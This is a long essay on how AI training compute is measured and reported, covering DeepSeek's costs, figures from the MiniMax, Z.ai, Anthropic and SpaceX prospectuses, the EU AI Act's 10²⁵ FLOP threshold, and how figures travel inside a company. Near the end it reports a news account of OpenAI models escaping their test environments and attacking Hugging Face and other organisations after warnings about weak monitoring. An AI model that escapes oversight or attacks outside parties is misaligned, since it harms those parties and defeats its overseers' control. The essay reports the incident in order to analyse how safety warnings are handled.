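DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during V3's training, so the compute budget's entry for repeated work is zero. That statement covers only the official run, and it would still be true if DeepSeek had previously started and abandoned another version of V3.

Nobody should add the hardware line to the others, because the rental price already covers V3's use of the same chips.

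DeepSeek itself might struggle to fill in the line for experiments, because one experiment can serve several models. V3 inherited two central parts of its design from V2, and R1 inherited V3's design. Charging all of the V2 research to V3 would overstate V3's cost, and charging none of it would understate that cost. The company could avoid an arbitrary split by publishing a single yearly total for shared research, alongside separate figures for each model's final run and teachers. It would also have to charge the 147,000 GPU-hours of R1 training to only one model, because a reader who added up the statements for V3 and R1 would otherwise count those hours twice.

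## What company prospectuses reveal about compute spending

DeepSeek is a private company, so it could choose which costs to publish. A company that wants to sell shares to the public has less choice, because it must first issue a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, issued prospectuses before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. SpaceX's became public in May and Anthropic's in October. These documents are better evidence of total compute spending than leaks or estimates, but they were written for investors, who mostly care about the total.

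### Who answers for the figures

A company listing in the US files its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as part of a registration statement, the S-1. An independent auditor examines the annual financial statements and their notes. Statements for part of a year are usually unaudited, including the nine-month statements Anthropic filed in November, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The auditor's opinion also doesn't cover figures elsewhere in the prospectus, such as revenue per dollar of compute, though the banks selling the shares usually ask the auditor to compare many of them with the company's records. In Hong Kong, the audit normally also covers the latest part-year.

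Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue to recover losses if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed and the underwriting banks are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care. The auditor is liable only for the statements it audited. Hong Kong law also makes directors and others who authorise a prospectus liable for untrue statements in it.

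OpenAI's safety researchers had nothing this strong to rely on, but the law would rarely catch an overrun by a single team. The overrun in the worked example cost $9.6 million, about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. A small misstatement can be material, for instance if it hides something illegal, but a routine overrun of that size would hardly matter to an investor. No SEC rule requires a company to break down its compute by team, so omitting the breakdown is not in itself a misstatement.

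Investors who buy on the stock exchange may also struggle to sue. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that they must show their shares came from the registered offering. Anthropic's offering contained about 980 million shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but existing holders may sell about 3.6 billion others before the usual waiting period ends, some from the first day. Someone who bought through a broker in the first week of trading may be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering.

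### How little goes into final runs

The prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai include each company's spending on R&D compute, a figure missing from DeepSeek's accounts. In the Epoch AI study *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those totals with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the companies' released models. OpenAI had no prospectus, so they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate based on press reports.

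| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Source of that total | Press reports | Prospectus | Prospectus |
| Share spent on final runs (estimate) | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |

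The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

These shares imply that R&D compute cost 10.4 times as much as the final runs at OpenAI, 4.4 times at MiniMax and 8.1 times at Z.ai. All three multiples are above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues gave for older models. Spending on experiments may have grown since then, but the two studies also differ in scope. Cottier and colleagues estimated the compute behind a particular model, while Denain and Wu count everything a company spent on R&D, including unsuccessful projects. At the three companies' multiples, DeepSeek's $5.6 million run would imply R&D compute of $25 million to $58 million.

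Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from others what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error margins. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train on. If that is right, part of the compute behind MiniMax's models appears in Anthropic's accounts, and MiniMax's R&D total understates what it took to make them.

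### From FLOP to dollars

The prospectuses supply only the R&D totals. To get the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu started from Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute and converted them:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They assumed a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.12 million GPU-hours and costs $2.25 million. Across all combinations of their assumptions, the same run costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from their assumed ranges, which gave a spread of results.

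DeepSeek's V3 run achieved the equivalent of about 35% on this measure, the top of the range used for the estimates. If MiniMax and Z.ai were as efficient, their final runs cost less than estimated.

The assumptions for reinforcement learning are less clear. Utilisation is lower there because the model spends much of its time generating attempts. The main text gives a range of 5 to 20%, but the appendix gives 1 to 10%, and the article doesn't explain which one produced the published shares. On the logarithmic scale Denain and Wu use, the midpoint is about 3.2% for the appendix's range and 10% for the main text's, so switching to the appendix's range would roughly triple the estimated cost of reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of the final-run cost under the higher range, the switch would raise MiniMax's share from 22.6 to 27.5% and Z.ai's from 12.3 to 15%. The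 main finding would still hold, but anyone reusing the method would need to know which range is correct.

A smaller problem affects the estimate for MiniMax-M2, the only model in the sample trained in an 8-bit number format. Denain and Wu assume its chips peak at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about one and a half times the 16-bit figure, but these chips run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. They may have taken the number from the specification of a slower version of the chip. If so, they overestimated M2's cost by about 30%.

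### Matching the spending to the models

A company pays to train a model before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending over 12 months with the models it released in the 12 months starting a quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with releases in calendar 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with releases from October 2024 to September 2025.

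A one-quarter lag is reasonable on average, but it can put a large run in the wrong period. If MiniMax had trained a model in September 2025 and released it the following January, the R&D total would include the training cost but the total for final runs would not. With so few models, one such case could change the share noticeably.

The biggest uncertainty is Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, because the company disclosed too little to calculate its training compute. Denain and Wu put the cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a middle estimate of $18 million. They think this is plausible because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. They describe $18 million as about 40% of the company's training compute for 2025, yet it is 56% of the $32 million in the table. Middle estimates from a simulation don't have to add up exactly, but this is a large gap.

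Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D compute falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the R&D total still includes Hailuo's experiments, but it allows a rough check on the main result. If the other final runs cost about $17 million, adding $5 million for Hailuo 02 gives a share of 16%, and adding $51 million gives 48%. Even if the other final runs cost about $33 million, the top of their range, Hailuo 02 would have to cost more than $37 million, twice its middle estimate, for final runs to exceed half of R&D compute.

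Z.ai's disclosed total covers only fees paid to outside providers, but Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, unlike MiniMax, which rents all its R&D compute. Z.ai's true R&D spending was therefore higher, and the share for final runs was probably lower than 12.3%. The difference may be small, because Z.ai seems to rely mainly on outside providers. If the owned and leased equipment added 20% to the total, the share would be 10.3%.

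All these shares are in dollars. Final runs make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips tend to do less useful arithmetic per hour during research, when jobs fail and machines sit idle between experiments. If OpenAI's final runs had 30% utilisation and everything else had 15%, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but 17.5% of the FLOP.

### Anthropic's first half of 2026

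Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed in November, raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Most of the coverage takes its compute figures from the company's half-year accounts and mixes numbers from the filing with journalists' estimates. The table separates the two, using Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

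| January to June 2026 | Amount | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | The filing |
| Serving customers | $2.38 billion | The filing, as "cost of revenue" |
| Free access to Claude | at most $640 million | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |

The last figure is the total minus the two figures above it, so any error in the estimate for free access carries over into it. It also includes Anthropic's use of Claude for everyday work, so it is not purely R&D compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives the same total of $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier.

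The filing doesn't appear to give a cost for any final training run. If the shares for the other three companies applied to the $5.93 billion, Anthropic's final runs in those six months would have cost between about $570 million and $1.3 billion. This is a rough estimate at best, because the shares come from earlier years and two of the three companies are far smaller than Anthropic.

Anthropic's draft prospectus can be used to check outside estimates of its 2025 spending. Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers, or $6.8 billion in total. The confidential draft, which Reuters saw in September, gave $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The estimate was about 7% too low, which is close given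 that the two totals may not cover exactly the same costs. This makes the $5 billion figure for OpenAI somewhat more credible, since it also came from press reports. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so that figure can't be checked against a prospectus yet.

The same article reports that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on compute and infrastructure in the coming year. That figure is almost certainly the value of contracts lasting many years. The amended filing puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895.4 billion, of which only $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months.

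### A single, shared resource

Anthropic's filing calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but Tom's Hardware reports that the filing doesn't disclose how the company decides the split between training, research and serving customers. The filing does say that Anthropic manages its various chips as one pool and assigns capacity where it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the "proprietary orchestration layer", the software that matches workloads to chips.

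"Most productive" could mean several things. Serving customers brings in revenue now, experiments may lead to a better model next year, and safety tests may show that a model shouldn't be released. Anthropic has to weigh these uses against each other, which is hard because, according to the filing, "customer demand exceeds available compute". Moving chips from safety testing to a late training run would change neither the compute total nor the cost of serving customers, so a reader can't tell what each team was allocated or whether it kept to that amount.

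Sharing chips also makes the accounting categories harder to check. A company must decide how much of a chip's cost to assign to serving customers and how much to research, and the split affects how profitable it looks. Anthropic kept about 85% of its first-half revenue after the cost of serving customers. If it had classified another $500 million of that cost as research, it would have kept 88%, with the same operating loss. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and its auditor examines the annual accounts. But a false classification like this could mislead investors even if the compute total was exact.

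A correct classification can also give an incomplete picture. Like most software companies, Anthropic counts the cost of developing its products as R&D rather than as a cost of revenue. In the newsletter analysis *Anthropic's S-1*, OnlyCFO notes that models less than about six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A model that earns money so briefly resembles a recurring expense more than a product developed once. When OnlyCFO moved half of R&D into the cost of revenue, Anthropic's gross margin fell to about 55.5%. OnlyCFO acknowledges that the choice of half is arbitrary, but some adjustment is reasonable when estimating what it costs to stay in the business.

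### The third quarter and short-term compute

Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November to add figures for the three months to September. Compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months came to $18.81 billion, which leaves about $9.86 billion for the third quarter, more than for the whole first half. Josh You also puts the quarter at nearly $10 billion in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

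About half of that, $5 billion, went on compute under short-term commitments, which, according to the filing, cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under long contracts. Anthropic attributed its operating loss of $567 million to this spending and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also attributes the loss to a surge in computing costs. But the $5 billion is the full price of the short-term compute, not just the premium for buying it late. If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, that premium would be about $1.7 billion. Without the donation charges, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

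Because of the higher price, spending is a poor measure of how much more computing Anthropic did. Its bill rose by about three-quarters from the second quarter to the third, but its chip-hours probably rose by less.

Short-term compute purchases are the closest thing in the filing to an overrun. Anthropic makes them when demand exceeds the capacity it ordered in advance, but they don't show that it exceeded a budget. It may have planned to buy some compute at short notice, since ordering too much years ahead is also expensive, and many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the chips. The extra demand may have come from customers, a training run that fell behind, or both.

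### The same contract in SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX is one of Anthropic's suppliers, so both companies' prospectuses describe the same chips. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. By October, after further deals, Anthropic's own filing gave a maximum of $120.5 billion into 2029.

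The SpaceX deals may account for much of Anthropic's short-term compute. They cost $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion for a full quarter, and a contract that either party can end in 90 days could well count as a short-term commitment. This is an inference from the contract terms, and actual payments may have differed as SpaceX delivered more capacity.

Allowing for timing, Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should match SpaceX's income from Anthropic, so a large error in either company's accounts could show up as a mismatch. A company's use of its own chips is harder to check, because no customer's accounts record it. According to the passage Willison quotes, SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of the two sites where it also rents capacity to Anthropic, but the passage doesn't give the amount or cost of the compute Grok used.

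## The EU's training-compute threshold and the dispute over what counts

The European Union measures training compute in operations, not in dollars as companies do in prospectuses for investors. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the total in the worked example. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties also apply to open-source models.

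The threshold is only an initial test. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but the provider must still meet its duties while the Commission decides. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. It can change the threshold too.

### Two weeks to notify

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a provider should know. According to the Act, training a large model takes planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so the Commission expects an estimate before the main pre-training run begins. A provider whose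 estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use while it develops the model.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines the timing more closely. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list six points at which a developer learns more about its final total, from planning the data centre up to a year ahead to finishing the run. They prefer the point at which the company commits chips to the run, which the study puts at a few days to two weeks before training in one place and three to four weeks in another. Either way, the regulator would hear before the company had used most of the compute, but there would be no trained model to examine yet.

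A company's internal allocation is therefore evidence of what it knew. If it assigned a team enough chips for 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it can hardly claim to have learned only at the end of training that the run would cross the threshold. An overrun can also start the two-week notification period. Suppose a team plans a run of 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP and decides halfway through to increase the total data by 10%, which raises the run to 1.045 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the team doesn't tell anyone, the company may miss the deadline even though no senior manager chose to.

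The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

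### An estimate within 30%

Providers can estimate the total from hardware use or from the model's design, the two standard methods. The European Commission accepts any method if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers must count every operation equally, whatever number format the chips use.

The margin is wide enough that an honest estimate below the threshold, such as 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is compatible with a true total above it, such as 1.04 × 10²⁵. It also allows for quite large mistakes about utilisation. In the worked example, utilisation fell from 40% to 30% and the run took 19.2 million GPU-hours. If the engineers calculated compute from those hours using the planned 40%, they would report 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.05 × 10²⁵, and the error would still be within the margin. If they took the utilisation figure from a monitoring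 tool that only checks whether a program is running, the error could be far larger.

Erben and colleagues want providers to use both methods and take the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For estimates of 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.12 × 10²⁵, the mean is about 0.95 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. The Commission didn't adopt this proposal, so a provider needs only one estimate.

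For estimating training compute from a model's design, the simple formula of six operations per parameter per training token is usually good enough. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. Decisions about which work to include can change the total much more.

### Three answers to what should count

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidance on measuring training compute in 2024. The Commission issued a draft of its own rules in the spring of 2025 and the final version that July. Between the two, Casper and colleagues proposed their seven principles. Developers should:

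1. count all the cost and compute they spend on the way to the final system;
2. leave out what it took to produce existing open resources;
3. leave out work done only to reduce risks to society;
4. use reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available;
5. produce an itemised account that an auditor can check, with reasons for any estimates and exemptions.

The last two are for lawmakers, who should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update both regularly.

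Separate thresholds would make it harder to avoid the rules by changing how a project gets its data. A developer can pay people to write training examples, which is expensive but uses almost no compute, or have a model generate them, which is cheap but takes many operations. A cost threshold would also cause disputes. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, but at the worked example's price and planned utilisation, it would cost about $14 million.

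A discarded branch is a version of a model that the developer trains for a while and then abandons. Casper and colleagues would count its compute, because otherwise a developer could hide a large part of a project. The European Commission's guidelines exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. Most discarded branches probably fall under that exclusion, although the guidelines don't name them. If the developer merges a branch's parameters into the final model, the branch counts. Compute lost when a run returns to an earlier checkpoint is harder to classify, because it updated the model's parameters but the developer discarded those updates.

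The Act's recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute. Under the guidelines, a provider must include the compute used to generate private training data, even for examples that it rejects. If a model writes 100 solutions and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But the compute for a failed experiment in generating data doesn't count if the developer discards the results. It may be hard to tell whether a large batch of rejected examples was part of making the dataset or a separate failed experiment.

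Erben and colleagues would usually exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, because a developer can reuse the data for other models, much like text written by people. They would include it when the data depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Generating one move took roughly 500 times as much compute as training on it, so excluding the games would have left out nearly all the compute.

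**Teacher models.** Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's draft with counting the teachers used in distillation. The final guidelines count only the compute a teacher uses to generate private data for the student, not the compute used to train the teacher. This reopens much of the loophole that Casper and colleagues illustrated with DeepSeek-V3. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses 0.1 × 10²⁵ to generate data, and trains a student with 0.8 × 10²⁵. The student's total is 0.9 × 10²⁵ under the final guidelines and 3.9 × 10²⁵ under the seven principles.

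If the company releases the teacher model in the EU, it has to meet the duties for that model. If it keeps the teacher for internal research, the Act may not cover the teacher. The Commission could still require the company to meet the duties for the student model because of the student's capabilities, but it would first have to assess those capabilities.

Casper and colleagues agree with the Forum that developers shouldn't have to count the compute behind existing open resources, since anyone can use them and they are often poorly documented. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, but not existing parameters that a provider builds into its model. Under a separate test, which Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification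 uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Because public data is exempt, a developer slightly over the threshold has an incentive to publish its synthetic data so that it can subtract the compute that produced it. Competitors would get the data for free, so most developers would hesitate to do this. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count the compute used to produce anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example in the previous six months.

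Under the Commission's rules, compute spent on tests that don't improve the model doesn't count toward the threshold. These tests include evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Training a model to refuse criminal requests does count, because it changes the parameters. Casper and colleagues worry that this discourages safety training, so they would exempt it if the developer could show an auditor that it reduced risk without making the model more capable. Erben and colleagues oppose this kind of exemption because safety training often improves capabilities too. Both concerns are reasonable, but counting safety training probably does little to discourage it unless the model is very close to the threshold.

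### A model with totals from 0.8 to 1.3

Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its final training run, 0.3 × 10²⁵ for generating private synthetic data, and 0.2 × 10²⁵ for discarded branches that contribute nothing to the final parameters. The table gives all amounts in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Counting rule | Synthetic data (0.3) | Discarded branches (0.2) | Total | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
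| Pre-training only | No | No | At most 0.8 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Probably not | Probably not | Probably 0.8 | Probably not |
| Joint Research Centre study | Only if tied to this model | No | 0.8 or 1.1 | Depends on the data |
| Commission's final guidelines | Yes | No | 1.1 | Yes |
| Seven principles | Yes | Yes | 1.3 | Yes |

The Forum's entries are uncertain because they rest on Casper and colleagues' account. Casper and colleagues criticise the earlier guidance for counting only end-to-end training and excluding discarded branches, but they do not always say which rules are the Forum's and which come from the Commission's draft.

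Whether the total crosses the threshold depends on the synthetic data. The final run accounts for 0.8, and adding only the discarded branches would bring the total to exactly 1.0, but the Act requires more than 1.0. If the developer published the synthetic data, the Commission's total would fall back to 0.8.

The same model can also have two correct compute figures under the European Commission's rules. The guidelines use a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, together with the kinds of output the model can generate, to decide whether it is general-purpose. (The draft had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).) For that test, the provider counts only compute that directly updates the parameters, which here is 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the systemic-risk test, it also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. A developer could therefore truthfully publish a training total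 below the systemic-risk threshold and still have a duty to notify.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be a real case of this kind. Its pre-training took about 0.97 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the six-operation formula. Another 0.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP for post-training and generating private synthetic data would bring it to the threshold, but the estimate is too rough to show whether it crossed.

### Whether to count more

The main argument for a broad count is that leaving out one kind of compute gives developers near the threshold a reason to move work there. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that training a model from an existing one can save up to about ten times the compute. They suggest that regulators allow for this saving, so a student model trained with 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP might count as up to 8 × 10²⁵. This would address distillation without requiring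 anyone to trace the teacher model's history. But ten is an upper estimate from experiments that weren't designed to measure the saving, and applying it to every student model would be unfair to some.

They also point out that, however training compute is counted, a developer can stay under the threshold by training a smaller model and letting it use more compute when it answers. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute.

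Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* for counting only pre-training compute, for three reasons. First, the research linking compute to performance mostly measures pre-training, so it provides no basis for a threshold on pre-training and post-training compute combined. Second, fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually added only about 1% to the compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Third, developers, often at other companies, fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recalculating the total each time would be a heavy burden.

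The third reason is weaker now, because the guidelines treat all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, and the one-third test exempts most outside companies. The second reason depends on how developers train models now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, and they treat it as a sign that the balance between pre-training and post-training is changing. DeepSeek later reported that R1's extra training took about 5% of the GPU-hours, which fits Heim and Koessler's argument better. But R1 dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about models in late 2026.

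Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which would count everything that directly updates the final parameters, including post-training. The study notes that not every author agrees with every claim in it, and that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

Heim and Koessler's first reason is harder to answer. They accept that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. If that gain takes only 1% more compute, a regulator learns almost nothing about the improvement by adding that 1% to the total. Heim and Koessler would rather use the threshold as a rough filter and then test the finished model.

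The difference between 0.8 and 1.1 hardly matters for a rough filter. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate developers cover the difference in less than three months. Distillation can make a much larger difference, because training the teacher can take any multiple of the compute used to train the student. The Commission's decision to leave out the teacher's training is therefore harder to defend than its decision to leave out discarded branches.

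A broader count also lowers the threshold in practice. Denain and Wu estimate that R&D compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. If developers had to add even part of that research to each model's total, the 10²⁵ threshold would cover much smaller models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the threshold at the end of 2024. In 2025, Erben and colleagues already thought 10²⁵ was too low and recommended 10²⁶, so that the regulator could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Casper and colleagues take no position on where the threshold should be, but lawmakers who adopted their way of counting would have to reconsider it.

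### Checking a declared figure

A notification should include the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation on training compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission can request it. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware estimate, the design estimate and one based on energy use. They would treat an implausible gap, such as a factor of more than ten, as evidence of a breach.

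That test might expose a huge omission, but it wouldn't catch the developer in the worked case. Leaving out the synthetic data lowers the total by only 27%, from 1.1 to 0.8, while honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Someone can also make the methods agree by deliberately entering false inputs.

Cloud companies could provide independent records, since they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Those records give only an upper limit on a training run's compute, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. A developer could also split a run between several clouds or use its own data centres, as Google does. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help.

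Regulators could also look for models that perform too well for their declared compute, or keep a register of large clusters to find developers that never notified them. An unusually good score might be a reason to ask questions, but it can also come from better data or a better method.

An itemised account would be more useful for the worked case. Casper and colleagues want a separate entry for each activity, with its purpose, the calculation, the cost and compute, and the evidence for any exemption. The synthetic data would then need its own line, and a developer that left it out would have to make a specific false statement instead of giving a slightly low total. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that companies would have to give regulators more sensitive information.

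Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. This would save effort for models far above or below the threshold, but for a model near it, the untracked compute could determine whether the duties apply.

### What the notice says about a team's budget

The Commission can learn very little from a FLOP figure about whether a team kept to its allocation. In the worked example, the provider would report 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and comply with the Act whether the run took the planned 14.4 million GPU-hours or the actual 19.2 million.

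More detailed notices could reveal some overruns. Erben and colleagues recommend one notice before training and others after it, with the number of chips, the training time and the utilisation. Someone comparing them would see the overrun in the worked example, but not who had approved the extra chips or which project had lost them. The Commission might be able to get those records by requesting them, but it would need a reason connected to the Act, and an internal dispute over chips doesn't obviously provide one.

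The count also excludes much of the compute that teams compete for. Exploratory research, failed experiments and safety evaluations can exceed their budgets without changing the notified total.

False internal labels can still cause a company to miss a required notification. Suppose a team spends 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training but records 0.5 × 10²⁵ of it as safety evaluation. Compliance staff who rely on the team's labels would exclude that portion and calculate a total of 0.7 × 10²⁵. They would see no reason to notify the Commission, and the company would be in breach because of the false label. Calculating the total from the model's design would expose the error if the team gave the right number of training tokens.

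## Who answers for compute figures inside a company

A false label on one team's jobs can put a company in breach of the EU's rules even if no executive lied. Several groups handle the compute figure before it reaches a regulator, and each might catch the error. AI companies don't seem to have published how they pass these figures upwards, so the chain below is an inference from how schedulers, invoices and company accounts usually work.

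### From the scheduler's log to the press release

In this version of the worked example, a team allocated 14.4 million GPU-hours uses 19.2 million, but its leader reports 14.4 million.

| Who holds the figure | Who can check it | Who gains if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The team | Teammates; the infrastructure group, from the scheduler's log | The leader, who hides an overrun (or exaggerates use to get more chips next quarter) |
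| The infrastructure group | Each team, for its own jobs; finance, from suppliers' invoices | The group, if hours lost to broken machines count as a team's use |
| Finance | The company's outside auditor, mainly for totals | Executives who want either research or customer service to look cheaper |
| Executives | Finance and infrastructure, who both work for them | Anyone who promised a release date, a cheap model or a share for safety |
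| The board | An auditor who reports to it directly, if there is one | Directors who hold shares or want a stock-market listing to go well |
| The public | Outsiders with the compute formula, for large errors only | The company, against its competitors |

Anyone who compared the leader's figure with the scheduler's log could disprove it in minutes. Finance has a slower check. Suppose the whole company used and paid for 60 million GPU-hours in those 60 days. If the team admits to only 14.4 million, finance has to charge the missing 4.8 million, worth $9.6 million, to someone else. Another team would probably object to being billed for hours it never used. But if the company keeps a large "shared" or "unassigned" category, 8% of its compute can be recorded there without being attributed to anyone.

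Nobody above the team can easily check what its compute hours were used for. If the team spent safety-testing hours on pre-training but still labeled them as safety testing, a director who asked might hear from both infrastructure and finance that the label was right, because both had copied it from the team.

Directors have a reason to ask about compute spending, since they can be liable for a false prospectus, but only when the sums are large enough to matter to investors. They also depend on executives for most of what they know, which is awkward when an executive made the decision in question, as at OpenAI and Tesla.

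### The warnings at OpenAI

An employee who notices a false figure can report it, but the person who receives the report may have a deadline to meet. The best public evidence of this problem is about security rather than compute. In September 2026 the New York Times reported, in a story reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next, that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

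The reporters saw the employees' messages, so the warning itself is well documented. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The story also doesn't establish that the monitoring they wanted would have prevented the attack. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it acknowledges in the story.)

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers found, but recognised "a need to move faster". He also said it had slowed some AI development. In the parts of his reply that were quoted or paraphrased, he didn't dispute what the executives had told the two employees.

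The message arrived, but by the employees' account the channel failed because the people who could act on the message were also responsible for the release date. A warning about compute would reach much the same people. However, more monitoring tends to delay a release, while more chips can speed it up, so an executive in a hurry will probably approve an overrun. The complaint that has no effect is then likely to come from the team that lost its chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team was in roughly this position when the leadership refused its requests for extra compute.

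### A compute threshold without a compute report

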